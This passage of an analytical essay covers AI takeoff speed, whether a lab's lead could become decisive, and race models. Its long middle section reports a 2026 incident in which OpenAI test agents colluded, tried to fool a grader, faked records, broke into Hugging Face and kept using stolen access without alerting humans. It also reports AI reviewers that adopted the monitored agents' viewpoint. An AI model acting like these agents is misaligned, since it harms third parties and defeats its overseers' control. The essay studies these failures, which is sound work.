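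Burtsev then links several labs. If each unit of improvement at one of two similar labs leads to a further 0.7 of a unit there and 0.4 at the other, neither lab can sustain an acceleration alone, because 0.7 is below 1, but together they can, because the total is 1.1. This shared acceleration is close to what Hanson described. If the labs became more secretive and the transfer between them fell from 0.4 to 0.2, the total would drop to 0.9 and the acceleration would fade.

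For one project to take off alone, its number would have to pass 1 while little of its gain reached other projects. Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) predicted that the major American labs would automate large parts of their research at about the same time, and that each lab's effective workforce would grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands within a year or two. Their numbers would then rise together, and the first lab to pass 1 might be only a few months ahead of the next.

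## Whether a lead of a few months could become decisive

If the leading labs automate their research within a few months of each other, the first will have a short head start. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, argued in *The free world must prevail* (2024), a chapter of his essay *Situational Awareness*, that "a lead of mere months could be decisive" if AI then improved very rapidly. Lawfare noted that he was raising money for an investment fund based on the same thesis.

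*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls the kind of view in which a short lead becomes decisive the dominance doctrine. In this argument, the leader gains a decisive strategic advantage only if four steps all hold: AI systems come to do most or all AI research, progress keeps speeding up through recursive self-improvement, the improvements stay with the leader, and the leader turns the gap into military or economic power before anyone can stop it. Someone who gave each step a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones held, would give that outcome a 24% chance.

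Amadori and colleagues quote an Anthropic pitch to investors that predicted the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". Google went from five months behind in June 2026 to first place in October, which counts against the prediction, although the later cycles have barely begun.

### The crossover point

Bostrom reasoned from a crossover point, after which an AI does most of the work of improving itself. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's summary of this part of his book, says he expected the effort going into improvement to rise after that point, since smarter systems are better at improving themselves, and further improvements to become easier. He concluded that takeoff would probably be fast or moderate, though the summary's author was not persuaded. Bostrom thought growth after the crossover made the leading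 project more likely to gain a decisive advantage "even if the takeoff is not fast", as quoted in a 2020 summary of *Superintelligence*.

A lab could take a long time to reach the crossover, because the work that people still do limits its overall speed. Other labs would probably be close to the crossover too. Katja Grace (2014) pointed out in *Superintelligence 7*, another discussion from the reading group, that before the crossover most of a project's improvement comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast.

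Bostrom's expectation that improvements would get easier is also open to doubt. In Burtsev's model they get harder as researchers use up the ideas that their current methods allow. Feedback from AI can make gains self-amplifying for a while, but the rising difficulty eventually stops this unless someone finds a new approach. When Burtsev varied only the strength of the feedback, the passage from AGI to superintelligence took 72 years with no feedback, 12 years with weak self-amplification, and less than six months with the strongest feedback he tried. No one has yet measured which strength is realistic. The leader might also exhaust the current methods first and have to wait for a new idea while its rivals caught up.

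### Two labs three months apart

Suppose lab B always has the capability that lab A had three months earlier. If capability doubles every four months, A has 2<sup>3/4</sup>, or about 1.7, times B's capability, however long the race lasts.

Now suppose that growth speeds up as capability rises, so that a system twice as capable improves at twice the percentage rate. A's capability is then proportional to 1/(T − t), where *t* is the date and *T* is the "blow-up date", at which the formula gives infinity. B's blow-up date falls three months after A's. When A has *r* months left, the ratio between the labs is

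A's capability / B's capability = (r + 3) / r

| Months left before A's blow-up date | Time until A next doubles | A's capability relative to B's |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 6 months | 1.25 |
| 6 | 3 months | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1.5 months | 2 |
| 1 | 2 weeks | 4 |
| 0.1 | 1.5 days | 31 |

B is three months behind A in every row, so a constant lag in months is compatible with an exploding gap in capability. The lags measured since 2023 therefore can't show by themselves that the labs will stay close. A year before the blow-up date, A's capability is only 1.25 times B's, a smaller lead than under steady doubling, so a close race is not evidence against the accelerating curve.

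Nobody has shown that AI follows this curve, and no real system reaches infinity. The last row of the table would require capability to double in a day and a half, although labs now spend months training a flagship model. Suppose instead that a doubling can never take less than one month. A's capability follows the curve until two months before the blow-up date, then doubles every month. Once B's capability also doubles every month, the ratio stays at 2<sup>3</sup>, or 8. The ratio levels off at 2.8 if the shortest possible doubling takes two months, and at 64 if it takes half a month.

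How much a lead matters depends on how many times capability doubles during it. "Capability" here means a quantity with a true zero, such as the amount of research a system can do in a week. The calculation doesn't work with scores on the Epoch index, because the index's zero is arbitrary.

The same reasoning applies to whole economies. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) notes that countries growing at the same exponential rate keep their relative sizes. If their growth rates keep rising for long enough, the leader pulls further ahead and could eventually produce more than 99% of the world's output. Forethought thinks this would happen only if the leading country tried hard to outgrow the others, and it leaves aside whether those countries would respond with force.

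### Whether the leader's gains stay private

*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) answers the common objection that a project could pull away only by innovating faster than everyone else combined. In its simple model, projects either publish their improvements or hoard them, and everyone can use what others publish. For example, the leader might make ten secret improvements a year and its closest rival nine, while everyone else publishes a hundred. After five years the leader could use 550 improvements and its rival 545, although the leader made less than a tenth of the total.

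A gap of five in 550 is under 1%, so hoarding alone gives the leader very little advantage. The gap becomes large only if a few extra improvements noticeably speed up the search for more, which Kokotajlo expected.

Today's labs don't keep their advantages for long. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) notes that the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one on a public leaderboard fell from 9.3% to 1.7% between January 2024 and February 2025, even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure. Some technology also spreads against its owner's wishes. Meta's LLaMA model leaked in March 2023, and a breach at OpenAI that year exposed details of its research.

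Abiri concludes that leads last for months, not decades. But he grants that sacrificing safety rules for speed might be rational if even a year of superiority were decisive. His evidence shows that leads have been short, but it doesn't show that a short lead can't be decisive.

Theft could remove a lead altogether. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes a five-level security scale on which AI companies are generally thought to be at level 2 or 3. Only a company at level 5 could withstand a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. A state that stole a model's weights would immediately gain all the leader's progress to date, though it would still need chips to run the model and people able to improve it. Aschenbrenner agrees with the sceptics about this risk. He expects that China could steal an automated AI researcher from a poorly protected American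 lab, start its own intelligence explosion, and perhaps finish first by taking less care.

Slower kinds of copying might not keep up. If every improvement at A reaches B after a fixed delay of *d* months, B can never be more than *d* months behind. But on the accelerating curve, when A has *r* months left, the ratio can still reach (*r* + *d*)/*r*, which again grows without limit as *r* approaches zero. To hold the ratio at 2, the delay would have to shrink with the time remaining, from three months when A has three months left to three days when A has three days left.

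Kokotajlo doubts that leaks and spying would speed up like this, because they depend on people and institutions that would still move at their usual pace. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build its first bomb. Tom Davidson, who wrote the Forethought analysis, argued in a LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* that preventing technology from spreading would take a large, coordinated effort. A commenter replied that if one country were advancing at a hundred times the normal speed, ideas wouldn't leak out of it a hundred times faster.

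Both points seem right, but they apply to different kinds of copying. Ideas spread only as fast as people carry them, while a finished model takes no longer to copy when it is more advanced. AI systems could also reconstruct a rival's methods from its products faster than people do now, but only while the rival kept selling those products. If it stopped, theft would be the main way to keep pace.

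### What transfer does in Burtsev's model

Labs A and B above differed only in timing. Burtsev's September 2026 model of linked labs also lets labs differ in how strongly a gain feeds further progress at the lab that made it (the within-lab terms) and at the others (the between-lab terms). If the leader has stronger within-lab feedback, the lag in months can grow too.

He compares three arrangements, each with several labs or national blocs. Research effort is relative to a baseline of 1, and the delay is the time before a gain speeds up further research.

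| | Closed labs | Open ecosystem | Global competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback within each lab or bloc | Leader exactly at the threshold of 1, others below | All below 1 | All below 1 |
| Transfer between them | Weak | Strong | Uneven |
| Research effort | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Delay | 0.3 years | 0.5 years | 1 year |
| Time until the first AGI | 10.4 years | 9.8 years | 9.0 years |
| Time from AGI to superintelligence | 6.1 years | 2.8 years | 4.5 years |

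In the closed arrangement, the gap between the labs widens gradually over many development cycles, and no lab breaks away within weeks. Labs in the open arrangement reach superintelligence fastest, even though they put in the least effort, because each builds on the others' gains. More sharing can therefore make it harder for one lab to dominate while leaving everyone less time to prepare.

Burtsev warns that all these parameters are illustrative. He chose them to distinguish between mechanisms, not to describe real companies or countries, and the dates aren't forecasts. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of transfer, because effort, delay and internal feedback change too.

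### Turning a gap into power

Aschenbrenner's main historical example is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and an American-led coalition destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000. He attributes the result to a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology. He expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so he argues that a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive.

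This example doesn't show that a lead of months would be decisive. At ten times the normal speed, three months would bring two and a half years of military progress, far less than the coalition's advantage. Aschenbrenner bases the stronger claim on a rapid intelligence explosion, in which a few months could separate roughly human-level systems from substantially superhuman ones. Those first superintelligences might be decisive even before wide deployment, for example by hacking a rival's armed forces and shutting them down.

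Kokotajlo's argument has a similar gap. He judged that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the entire world as it was 30 years earlier. He then borrowed AI researcher Paul Christiano's expectation that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. Thirty years of progress would then take three years at the slower speed and less than four months at the faster one. He estimated at least a 30% chance that a single project would become able to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

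Kokotajlo equated a six-month lead with 15 to 150 years of progress during the Industrial Revolution, but his multiplier of 10 to 100 gives 5 to 50 years. A three-month lead equals 2.5 to 25 years, which falls short of his 30-year standard for a decisive lead even at the highest multiplier. He called his essay an argument by analogy and said he was not a historian.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a slight lead confers dominance, however capable the AI is. Very advanced AI might let its owner dominate rivals who have only today's systems, but not rivals whose systems are nearly as good. They suggest that, on a scale of numbered capability levels, a decisive advantage might require level 30 against level 15. If each level is a doubling, lab A in the table is about five levels ahead when it is 31 times as capable. It would be 15 levels ahead only about four minutes before the blow-up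 date, long after the formula had stopped being realistic. The level numbers are only an example, though, and some abilities could matter suddenly, such as a way to find previously undetectable submarines.

Power may also depend on things that take longer to build than software. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite research suggesting that military strength depends mainly on large numbers of important weapons, and slow progress in robotics would make those hard to produce quickly. Hacking needs no factories, so it is probably the fastest way to use a short lead. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that few cyberattacks have had a large effect, even in wars between states with advanced cyber forces. That record may be a poor guide now that AI can find serious software flaws in large numbers, though defenders can use the same systems to fix them.

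Rivals could also act before the lead became decisive. A state that believed an opponent was about to gain permanent dominance would have a strong reason to sabotage the opponent's data centres or fire missiles at them. Dan Hendrycks and co-authors have proposed making this threat the basis of a deterrence regime called mutually assured AI malfunction. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it might gain some time but doubt that it would last, because better algorithms and distributed training would eventually make large data centres unnecessary. They also argue that if projects became too secure to sabotage, only missile strikes would be left, with a risk of nuclear war.

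However, a rival has to notice the danger in time. On the accelerating curve, A's lead grows from twofold to fourfold in two months, which gives a government little time to recognise a threat and agree on a response. Kokotajlo thought that other projects trying to unite against the leader would find it harder to pool AI research than to join a trade embargo. He also thought a successful coalition would be another project that might become dominant.

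For a company, the most immediate constraint is probably its own government. In the discussion under Grace's post, Christiano thought an economically dominant firm was much more likely to have its assets seized than to start taking the world's resources by force. Another participant had argued that a team with a billion dollars would not need a roughly 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the world, because controlling a well-chosen part of the economy, such as armies, might be enough. Christiano answered that a thousandfold rise would leave the team smaller than the world's militaries. Frontier labs now have far more than a billion dollars, so they would need a smaller multiple. Christiano did agree with Bostrom that a very fast change in capability could produce a decisive advantage, especially if it took most of the world by surprise.

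An advantage is also decisive only if its holder uses it. The United States had the only atomic bombs for four years after 1945 and didn't try to conquer the Soviet Union. Participants in the same discussion disagreed about whether an attempt could have succeeded. One reader of Bostrom suggested that a state would refuse a gamble with even odds of world control or destruction, while an AI with different attitudes to risk might accept it.

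The leading lab might not control the system that gives it the lead. Amadori and colleagues say that the dominance doctrine and what they call the extinction doctrine share expectations about speed but differ mainly on this point. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that the faster AI improves, the more likely people are to lose control of it, so the conditions that make a lead large also make it less likely that any human group will hold it. Partly for this reason, they lower the payoff of racing alone in their model of two rivals from 4 to 3. That equals the payoff when neither side races, so racing is no longer always the better choice. They stress that only the order of these numbers matters.

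A lead of a few months seems unlikely to be decisive while capability takes months to double. A decisive lead becomes a serious possibility if capability starts doubling in weeks and rivals cannot steal the results. Even then, the leader would need an advantage it could use quickly, such as an overwhelming ability to hack.

### Observations that would show the gap opening

Fast progress alone wouldn't show that the gap was widening, since steady doubling keeps the ratio constant at any speed. The warning sign would be each doubling taking less time than the last, though there might not be many doublings to observe. On the accelerating curve, if one doubling takes four months and the next takes two, only two months then remain before the blow-up date.

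A process that has just become self-amplifying looks much like ordinary acceleration, so Burtsev proposes measuring the causes: how much a better AI researcher raises the productivity of later research, how much of that gain reaches the next system, and how long each development cycle takes. It would be a warning if each gain in research ability were becoming more effective at producing the next. Anthropic, which has published the most detailed figures on its own automation, hasn't yet found a sustained doubling of its overall pace.

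How far a follower trails in capability depends on how long it takes to match a new method and how quickly the leader's capability doubles. If imitation takes four months and capability doubles every four months, the follower is one doubling behind. If capability doubles every month instead, the same published lag of four months leaves the follower four doublings behind, and the leader is 16 times as capable.

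Most of these quantities are visible only inside the labs, but outsiders could notice some changes. Kokotajlo expected leading companies to "go quiet" early in the transition and hoard their innovations while investors or governments paid their costs. A longer delay between finishing a model and releasing it would fit this pattern, although labs also withhold models for safety reasons. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in 2025 that countries weren't yet racing to AGI, because researchers still moved between labs and countries, many frontier models had open weights, and governments invested relatively little in the most advanced systems. The American limits on overseas computing that took effect in November 2026 move away from those conditions. If leading labs also stopped their researchers from leaving for rivals, or a government took over a lab's finances, a private lead would be easier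 to keep.

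## Whether AI systems hold one another back

If no lab's lead becomes decisive, several labs may have comparable systems when AGI arrives. Some writers hoped that many AGIs would be safer than one, but that hope also depends on the systems stopping one another from doing harm. Competition among companies doesn't make the systems do this. A company competes by selling a better or cheaper model, which doesn't require its models to monitor a rival's models or interfere with them.

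Today's models are mostly products that people direct. A customer sets the task, the developer sets the limits, and either can stop the work. Thousands of agents running at once may also be copies of one model, in which case they don't provide thousands of independent judgments.

In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents found a way to communicate that no one had intended. They weren't AGIs, but they were capable and roughly equal, and people did not intervene for several days. Their behavior is probably the best evidence so far on whether such a group restrains its own members.

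### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access. To measure the models' full abilities, OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards that its commercial models run with. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that the agents later discussed with one another.

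Agents stuck on impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. Some noticed traces of other agents in a software service they all used, and on 8 July one of them began leaving messages there. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were posting. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The three investigators, two from METR and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI did not pay them but gave them free use of its models, and it could remove non-public information from their report.

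The agents soon found how to produce the correct answers without solving the tasks. But they expected a grader to read the record of their work and reject any answer obtained by cheating. Hundreds of them therefore worked on ways to fool the grader, such as tampering with the grading process or faking the records. OpenAI had never set up such a check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

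The attack grew out of this work. The agents targeted Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for clues about how the grader worked. They found login credentials that people had left exposed online, and on 11 July they broke in. About 700 agents took part, including more than 90% of the 533 that had been using the message board for at least four hours before the attack began. Participation had been about 20% until one agent showed that it could get data out.

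Many agents also put the group ahead of their own tasks. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances but would give the others information about the grader. One agent with a large budget left objected that stopping early would throw away its chance of success. Others urged it to stop anyway, and it agreed. Wijk and colleagues noticed no agents that used the others' work without contributing. Goertzel and Pitt had recommended a mutually supportive community of AGIs, but these agents used their close mutual support to cheat.

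### The agents that objected

Many of the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that refused to take part after concluding that another agent was doing something malicious. A second agent decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines because it considered the ethical risk too great, but it kept using the stolen access.

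One objection did stop another agent. An agent that had got into an email account considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. It worried that this would manipulate a real person, so it asked the message board for consent or a veto. Another agent vetoed the idea, and the first one obeyed. The vetoing agent seems to have had the same name as the one that found the Hugging Face credentials and first got data out of the company's servers. If they were the same agent, the one that objected to deceiving a person by email also took part in breaking into a company.

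None of the agents alerted a human. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found between three and six agents that considered doing so. Some decided that reporting wasn't their task, while others saw no easy way to do it and did not look for one. One agent called for urgent containment after finding a private key, but it posted the appeal on the message board. The search relied on an AI classifier, which may have missed cases.

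The agents developed ways of stopping one another. They used words such as HOLD, STOP and VETO, and recognised particular agents as the owners of shared resources. One agent wanted to replace a file belonging to another agent that was not responding, so it announced a countdown and acted only when no one objected. Another proposed a riskier step and allowed about 40 seconds for a veto. The agents mostly used these rules to avoid getting in each other's way. Apart from the email veto and a few minor changes of plan, they rarely used them to prevent harm to outsiders.

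Other agents didn't end the attack either. Early on 12 July, a large share of the attacking agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. The investigators don't know why, but suspect an outside process killed them. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one experimental OpenAI model, and nearly all the others were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells. The incident is therefore evidence of how one lab's models behaved under unusual conditions, and we can't infer from it whether Claude or Gemini agents would have refused the invitation to join, reported it, or accepted it as readily. However, Wijk and colleagues mention reports of similar improvised message boards among other companies' agents.

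### Equal power

Copies of one model are about as equal in ability as AI systems can be, so the group met this condition better than any set of rival labs could. But OpenAI had given the agents different budgets, and some could run for days. The agent that started the message board handed its work to a newcomer with the same task because the newcomer had far more budget left. The newcomer became a leading coordinator. At first it sent about a fifth of the assignments on the board, and 9 of 30 agents that the investigators sampled at random had received work traceable to it.

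The same thing could happen among AGIs from different labs. If two systems perform equally well on a test but one company can run ten times as many copies for ten times as long, that company can get far more work done with its system.

The OpenAI agents did not restrain one another, even though no single agent could have overpowered the rest. Goertzel and Pitt had imagined one member going wrong while the others stayed sound. In July, most of the active agents went wrong together, so no sound majority was left to correct them. Rough equality among AI systems limits what one rogue system can do to the others, but it does not protect an outsider when all the systems pursue the same goal.

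Hugging Face's response to an intrusion suggests that AI systems don't always need equal power to hold one another back. *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company first detected the intrusion with the help of AI. It then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days. GLM-5.2 was several months behind the best closed models in cyber skills, but it was enough because the defenders controlled the machines under attack and could revoke the stolen credentials. This fits Omohundro's claim that weaker parties can survive alongside stronger ones, although people made the decisions here.

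### Independence

A group can correct a member only if the others don't make the same mistake at the same time. Goertzel and Pitt did not list this independence as a condition, and the community they described was largely homogeneous.

If each of 1,200 agents independently had a 1% chance of reporting the attack, the chance that none of them would report it would be 0.99<sup>1200</sup>, or about one in 170,000. If the agents were so alike that either all of them would report it or none would, that chance would be 99%. The agents in July were somewhere in between, since a few behaved differently from the rest. But adding copies of the same model adds much less protection than adding the same number of independent agents would.

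Using a different model does not guarantee an independent check. On 19 July, agents running on another of OpenAI's internal models found material that the earlier agents had left behind. According to OpenAI, they used it to regain administrator access to the shared software service. They continued the break-in rather than treating the material as evidence of it.

Models from separate companies should be more independent, but the copying that keeps labs close in capability also makes their models more alike. A model trained on a rival's answers can learn the rival's mistakes along with its skills. AGIs could therefore be evenly matched because they had a common source, which would make them worse at catching one another's faults.

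Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 against OpenAI's agents is a rare real case of one developer's model helping to deal with another's. But the response was independent of OpenAI mainly because Hugging Face was a separate organisation. It was the victim of the attack and would have wanted to stop it whichever model it used.

### Similar ethics

Similar ethics were meant to let the members agree on what counted as going astray. Many of the OpenAI agents did know that the attack was out of bounds, but most of them joined anyway. One wrote in its reasoning that the exploit was outside the intended scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The members of a community must therefore agree on what is wrong and also give that judgement more weight than finishing the task or going along with the others.

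A shared goal seems to have done more than loyalty to the group to bring the agents together. Wijk and colleagues had an AI system classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing several motives for each. It labeled 97 as seeking information about the grader or access to it, 89 as seeking solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 as trying to help their peers or the group. The investigators did not have time to check these labels closely, so the conclusion holds only if the labels are roughly right.

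Values that designers might well want AGIs to have, such as keeping promises and helping others, could also serve a group whose aim was to cheat. One agent had promised to run an experiment that would probably make it fail its own task, and then tried to delay. Another agent pressed it to keep the promise because the result would help hundreds of others. The first agent appealed to fairness in its reasoning and seems to have decided to run the experiment.

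OpenAI traces much of the behaviour to training. It had trained the main model to persist with difficult tasks and to work with other agents. In some tasks, training had also rewarded agents for reaching the right result even though they used tools or information they weren't supposed to have. OpenAI later reviewed the agents' reasoning during one training run and found that they probed their surroundings in forbidden ways more often as the run went on. Unauthorised communication stayed about as common overall, but its more serious forms, such as sharing data that other agents weren't meant to have, rose sharply.

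The incident also shows how a designer's mistake can spread to most of a community, as Sotala and Yampolskiy had warned. Every copy of a model can learn the same bad lesson from one training run, and the copies will then have similar ethics with the same flaw.

### Inspecting one another

The agents understood each other remarkably well, even though they could read one another's messages but not one another's reasoning. The first message on the main board was a few words asking for ideas about a flaw that led nowhere, and other agents soon worked out what was happening. Wijk and colleagues think this may be because the agents were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. In July, this understanding mainly helped the agents cooperate, whereas Goertzel and Pitt had hoped it would help AIs correct one another.

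Trust was harder to establish because anyone could post under any name. On 13 July one agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another and set off an unwanted response. The agents began signing important messages with cryptographic keys, which let a reader check that two messages came from the same sender. At least 19 agents published keys and sent 429 signed messages that day. At least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature. Omohundro had wanted technical ways for AIs to prove things about themselves to one another. The agents invented a simple one in a few days, although it proves only who sent a message and not whether the sender's intentions are good.

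Inspection also depends on honest records. About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had successfully faked. All the fakes that the investigators found were small tests, but more careful ones would have been harder to detect. The agents described their plans openly in their reasoning and made little effort to disguise it, so an inspector with access to that reasoning would have found plenty of evidence. This may not last, because an agent that expected others to read its reasoning might write it differently.

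The investigation was also a test of whether one AI system can inspect others. The transcripts were too long for three people to read in six days, so Wijk and colleagues had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. The team found that these reviewers often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reviewing. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a description that made it look harmless. The reviewer did not make clear that the change was malicious and the description deceptive. A second reviewer then suggested that the first might have exaggerated the problem, because the other agents on the message board had approved the change.

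The investigators saw no evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol was lying to them but couldn't rule it out. The same model had taken part in the attack, so some of the reviewers were reading transcripts from copies of themselves. A reviewer from another developer might have been more critical, or it might have accepted the transcript's account and made the same mistake, because being able to read another system's reasoning is not enough if the reviewer adopts that system's point of view.

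### Time and means to act

The July attack moved quickly, but much more slowly than the hard takeoff that worried Goertzel and Pitt. The agents went from running their first commands on one Hugging Face machine to having administrator access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. Other agents followed events on the message board throughout and had time to object or raise the alarm, but they were not inclined to and may not have known how.

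The people responsible for the agents had much longer. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs that its models were getting out of their test environments and failed to act on them. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Agents were still exchanging messages in late June |
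| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, which staff traced to ExploitGym agents | On-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the test |
| 4 to 5 July | The agents' activity made the shared software service crash, and staff found that someone had taken control of it | OpenAI replaced the service, added protections and resumed testing on 7 July |
| By 13 July | Hugging Face detected the intrusion | Hugging Face shut the agents out |
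| 19 to 20 July | A new alert led OpenAI to connect its agents with the attack | OpenAI stopped the tests and told Hugging Face |

OpenAI says its incident-response leaders did not know about the message board, or how much it mattered, when they dealt with the crash in early July. Some of its employees had seen agents communicating weeks earlier. Even a perfectly reliable AI informant would have needed someone to receive its report and treat it as urgent.

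Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked its requests. The requests contained real attack commands, and the filters could not distinguish a defender from an attacker, so Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own machines. Rules that developers had set for customers thus kept some of the world's most capable AI systems from helping against a group of rogue agents. Having many equally capable AIs offers little protection if the ones that could help are not allowed to.

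In its shorter public account, OpenAI concluded that safeguards will have to work as fast as the agents do. People can't follow messages among thousands of agents in real time, so AI systems will probably have to do some of the monitoring.

### Whether anyone has tried the proposal

A defender of the 2012 proposal can reply that none of these agents was built to police others or had the authority to do so. They were instructed to solve security tasks. OpenAI had trained most of them to persist and to collaborate, had given some of them impossible tasks, and had removed safeguards that might have held them back. The proposal was to deliberately build a community of AGIs that had good values and could inspect one another. On this view, the July incident is little evidence of whether such a community would work.

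This reply seems largely right. The agents were equal in power but met few of the other conditions, so their failure to restrain one another doesn't refute the proposal. It does count against the looser hope that restraint will emerge by itself wherever there are many comparable AI systems. These agents formed a community without anyone's help, dividing up the work and making rules, but almost none of that effort went into protecting outsiders.

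OpenAI also has some evidence that AI systems are better at holding one another back when they are assigned to check. One of its coding products has a mode in which a second model reviews any action by the first that needs special permission, and can block it or ask the user to confirm it. OpenAI applied this system to transcripts from the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript tested. In a separate experiment, OpenAI gave models the same kind of security tasks but used the instructions and software that its customers get. The models' tendency to attack systems outside their task fell by a factor of more than 100.

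These results are preliminary, and OpenAI was testing its own products after the event. The reviewer's task was also easier than it would have been in July, because the agents in a transcript can't react to being watched. The real agents spent days trying to deceive a grader that didn't exist, and they might have tried as hard to deceive a real reviewer.

A reviewer of this kind also differs from what Goertzel and Pitt had in mind, because the company appoints it, decides what it should look for, and can switch it off. If it works, people are using one AI system to restrain another. That may be more useful in practice than a community of AGIs that correct one another on their own initiative, but it depends on the company wanting the restraint and paying attention to the results.

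A fairer trial of the 2012 idea would use models from several developers, working on separate tasks in a shared environment. Each model would need the authority to halt another and a reliable way to reach a person. Researchers would have to count how often the models stopped harmless work as well as how often they let harmful work continue, since a system that objected to everything would be useless even if it seemed vigilant. Some of the models would also need a reason to go along with the wrongdoing, as the agents in July had. Outside a laboratory, companies would have to let a rival's model interrupt their own.

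## Whether competition has made the labs more careful

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did little to restrain one another, and people at the companies involved had to contain the damage. Competing companies might still restrain one another even if their AI systems don't.

Restraint among labs can mean four things. A lab can block a rival, for example by cutting off its access to a model. It can hold itself back by pausing its own training or keeping a model off the market. Several labs can agree to hold back together, or a government can force them to. A pause shows that a lab was being careful, but it is evidence that competition made the lab more careful only if a rival helped cause it.

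### How a race can erode precautions

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) offers a mathematical counterpart to James Miller's worry that having more developers would lead each to take more risks. It models a race to build the first AI, assuming that finishing first brings an enormous advantage. Each of *n* teams has a random capability between 0 and μ, then chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the winner's safety is 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of succeeding and otherwise causes a disaster.

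A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. The teams don't mind who wins when *e* is 0, and they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety *s* by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and succeeding in place of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases it has added to its own risk for nothing. The gain and the loss balance when

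*s* = μ / (*e* × *n*)

or at total safety if the formula gives more than 1. More teams and more enmity therefore both lead to fewer precautions. A larger μ leads to more of them, because skill then matters more than cutting corners.

The table applies their formulas to a race with full enmity and μ = 2, where the largest possible gap in capability is worth twice as much as dropping every precaution.

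| What each team knows | Risk of disaster, two teams | Risk of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that knowledge of the teams' capabilities could make the race more dangerous. When every team's capability is public, the most capable team always wins, and its safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by *e*, the level of enmity between teams. If it took more precautions, the second team would gain by cutting its own and winning. The narrower the lead, the fewer precautions the winner takes. With full enmity, a team that leads by 0.3 causes a disaster 70% of the time. If the labs were in a race like this one, having similar capabilities would make a disaster more likely.

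Lower enmity reduces the risk, and halving *e* cuts it from 67% to 45% for five fully informed teams. Having fewer teams also reduces the risk, except in some cases where each team knows only its own capability. In those cases only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals, so adding teams can lower the risk when skill matters a great deal. With *e* at 0.5 and μ at 5, going from two teams to five lowers it from 3% to 1.3%.

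The model has one race with one winner, and each team sets its precautions once. Real labs watch one another and can change their precautions at any time.

### When rivals slow down

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), the economists Fudenberg and Koh model an AI race that can go on indefinitely. At every moment, each of two firms chooses how fast to develop AI, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). Safety, which includes alignment research and the readiness of institutions, advances at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger unless the leading firm's AI gets ahead of safety. Then a disaster can happen at any moment, and the risk can grow with the gap. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, a firm's profit grows with its own capability at rate α and shrinks with its rival's at a lower rate β.

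Since a disaster would ruin both firms, each has a selfish reason to want the other to survive. Whether they slow down depends on the "effective hazard", a single number for how dangerous it would be to race from the point where capability and safety are level. Fudenberg and Koh compare racing with pacing, in which the firm that is behind catches up while the leader waits, and then both advance only as fast as safety does. The last column below assumes α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5.

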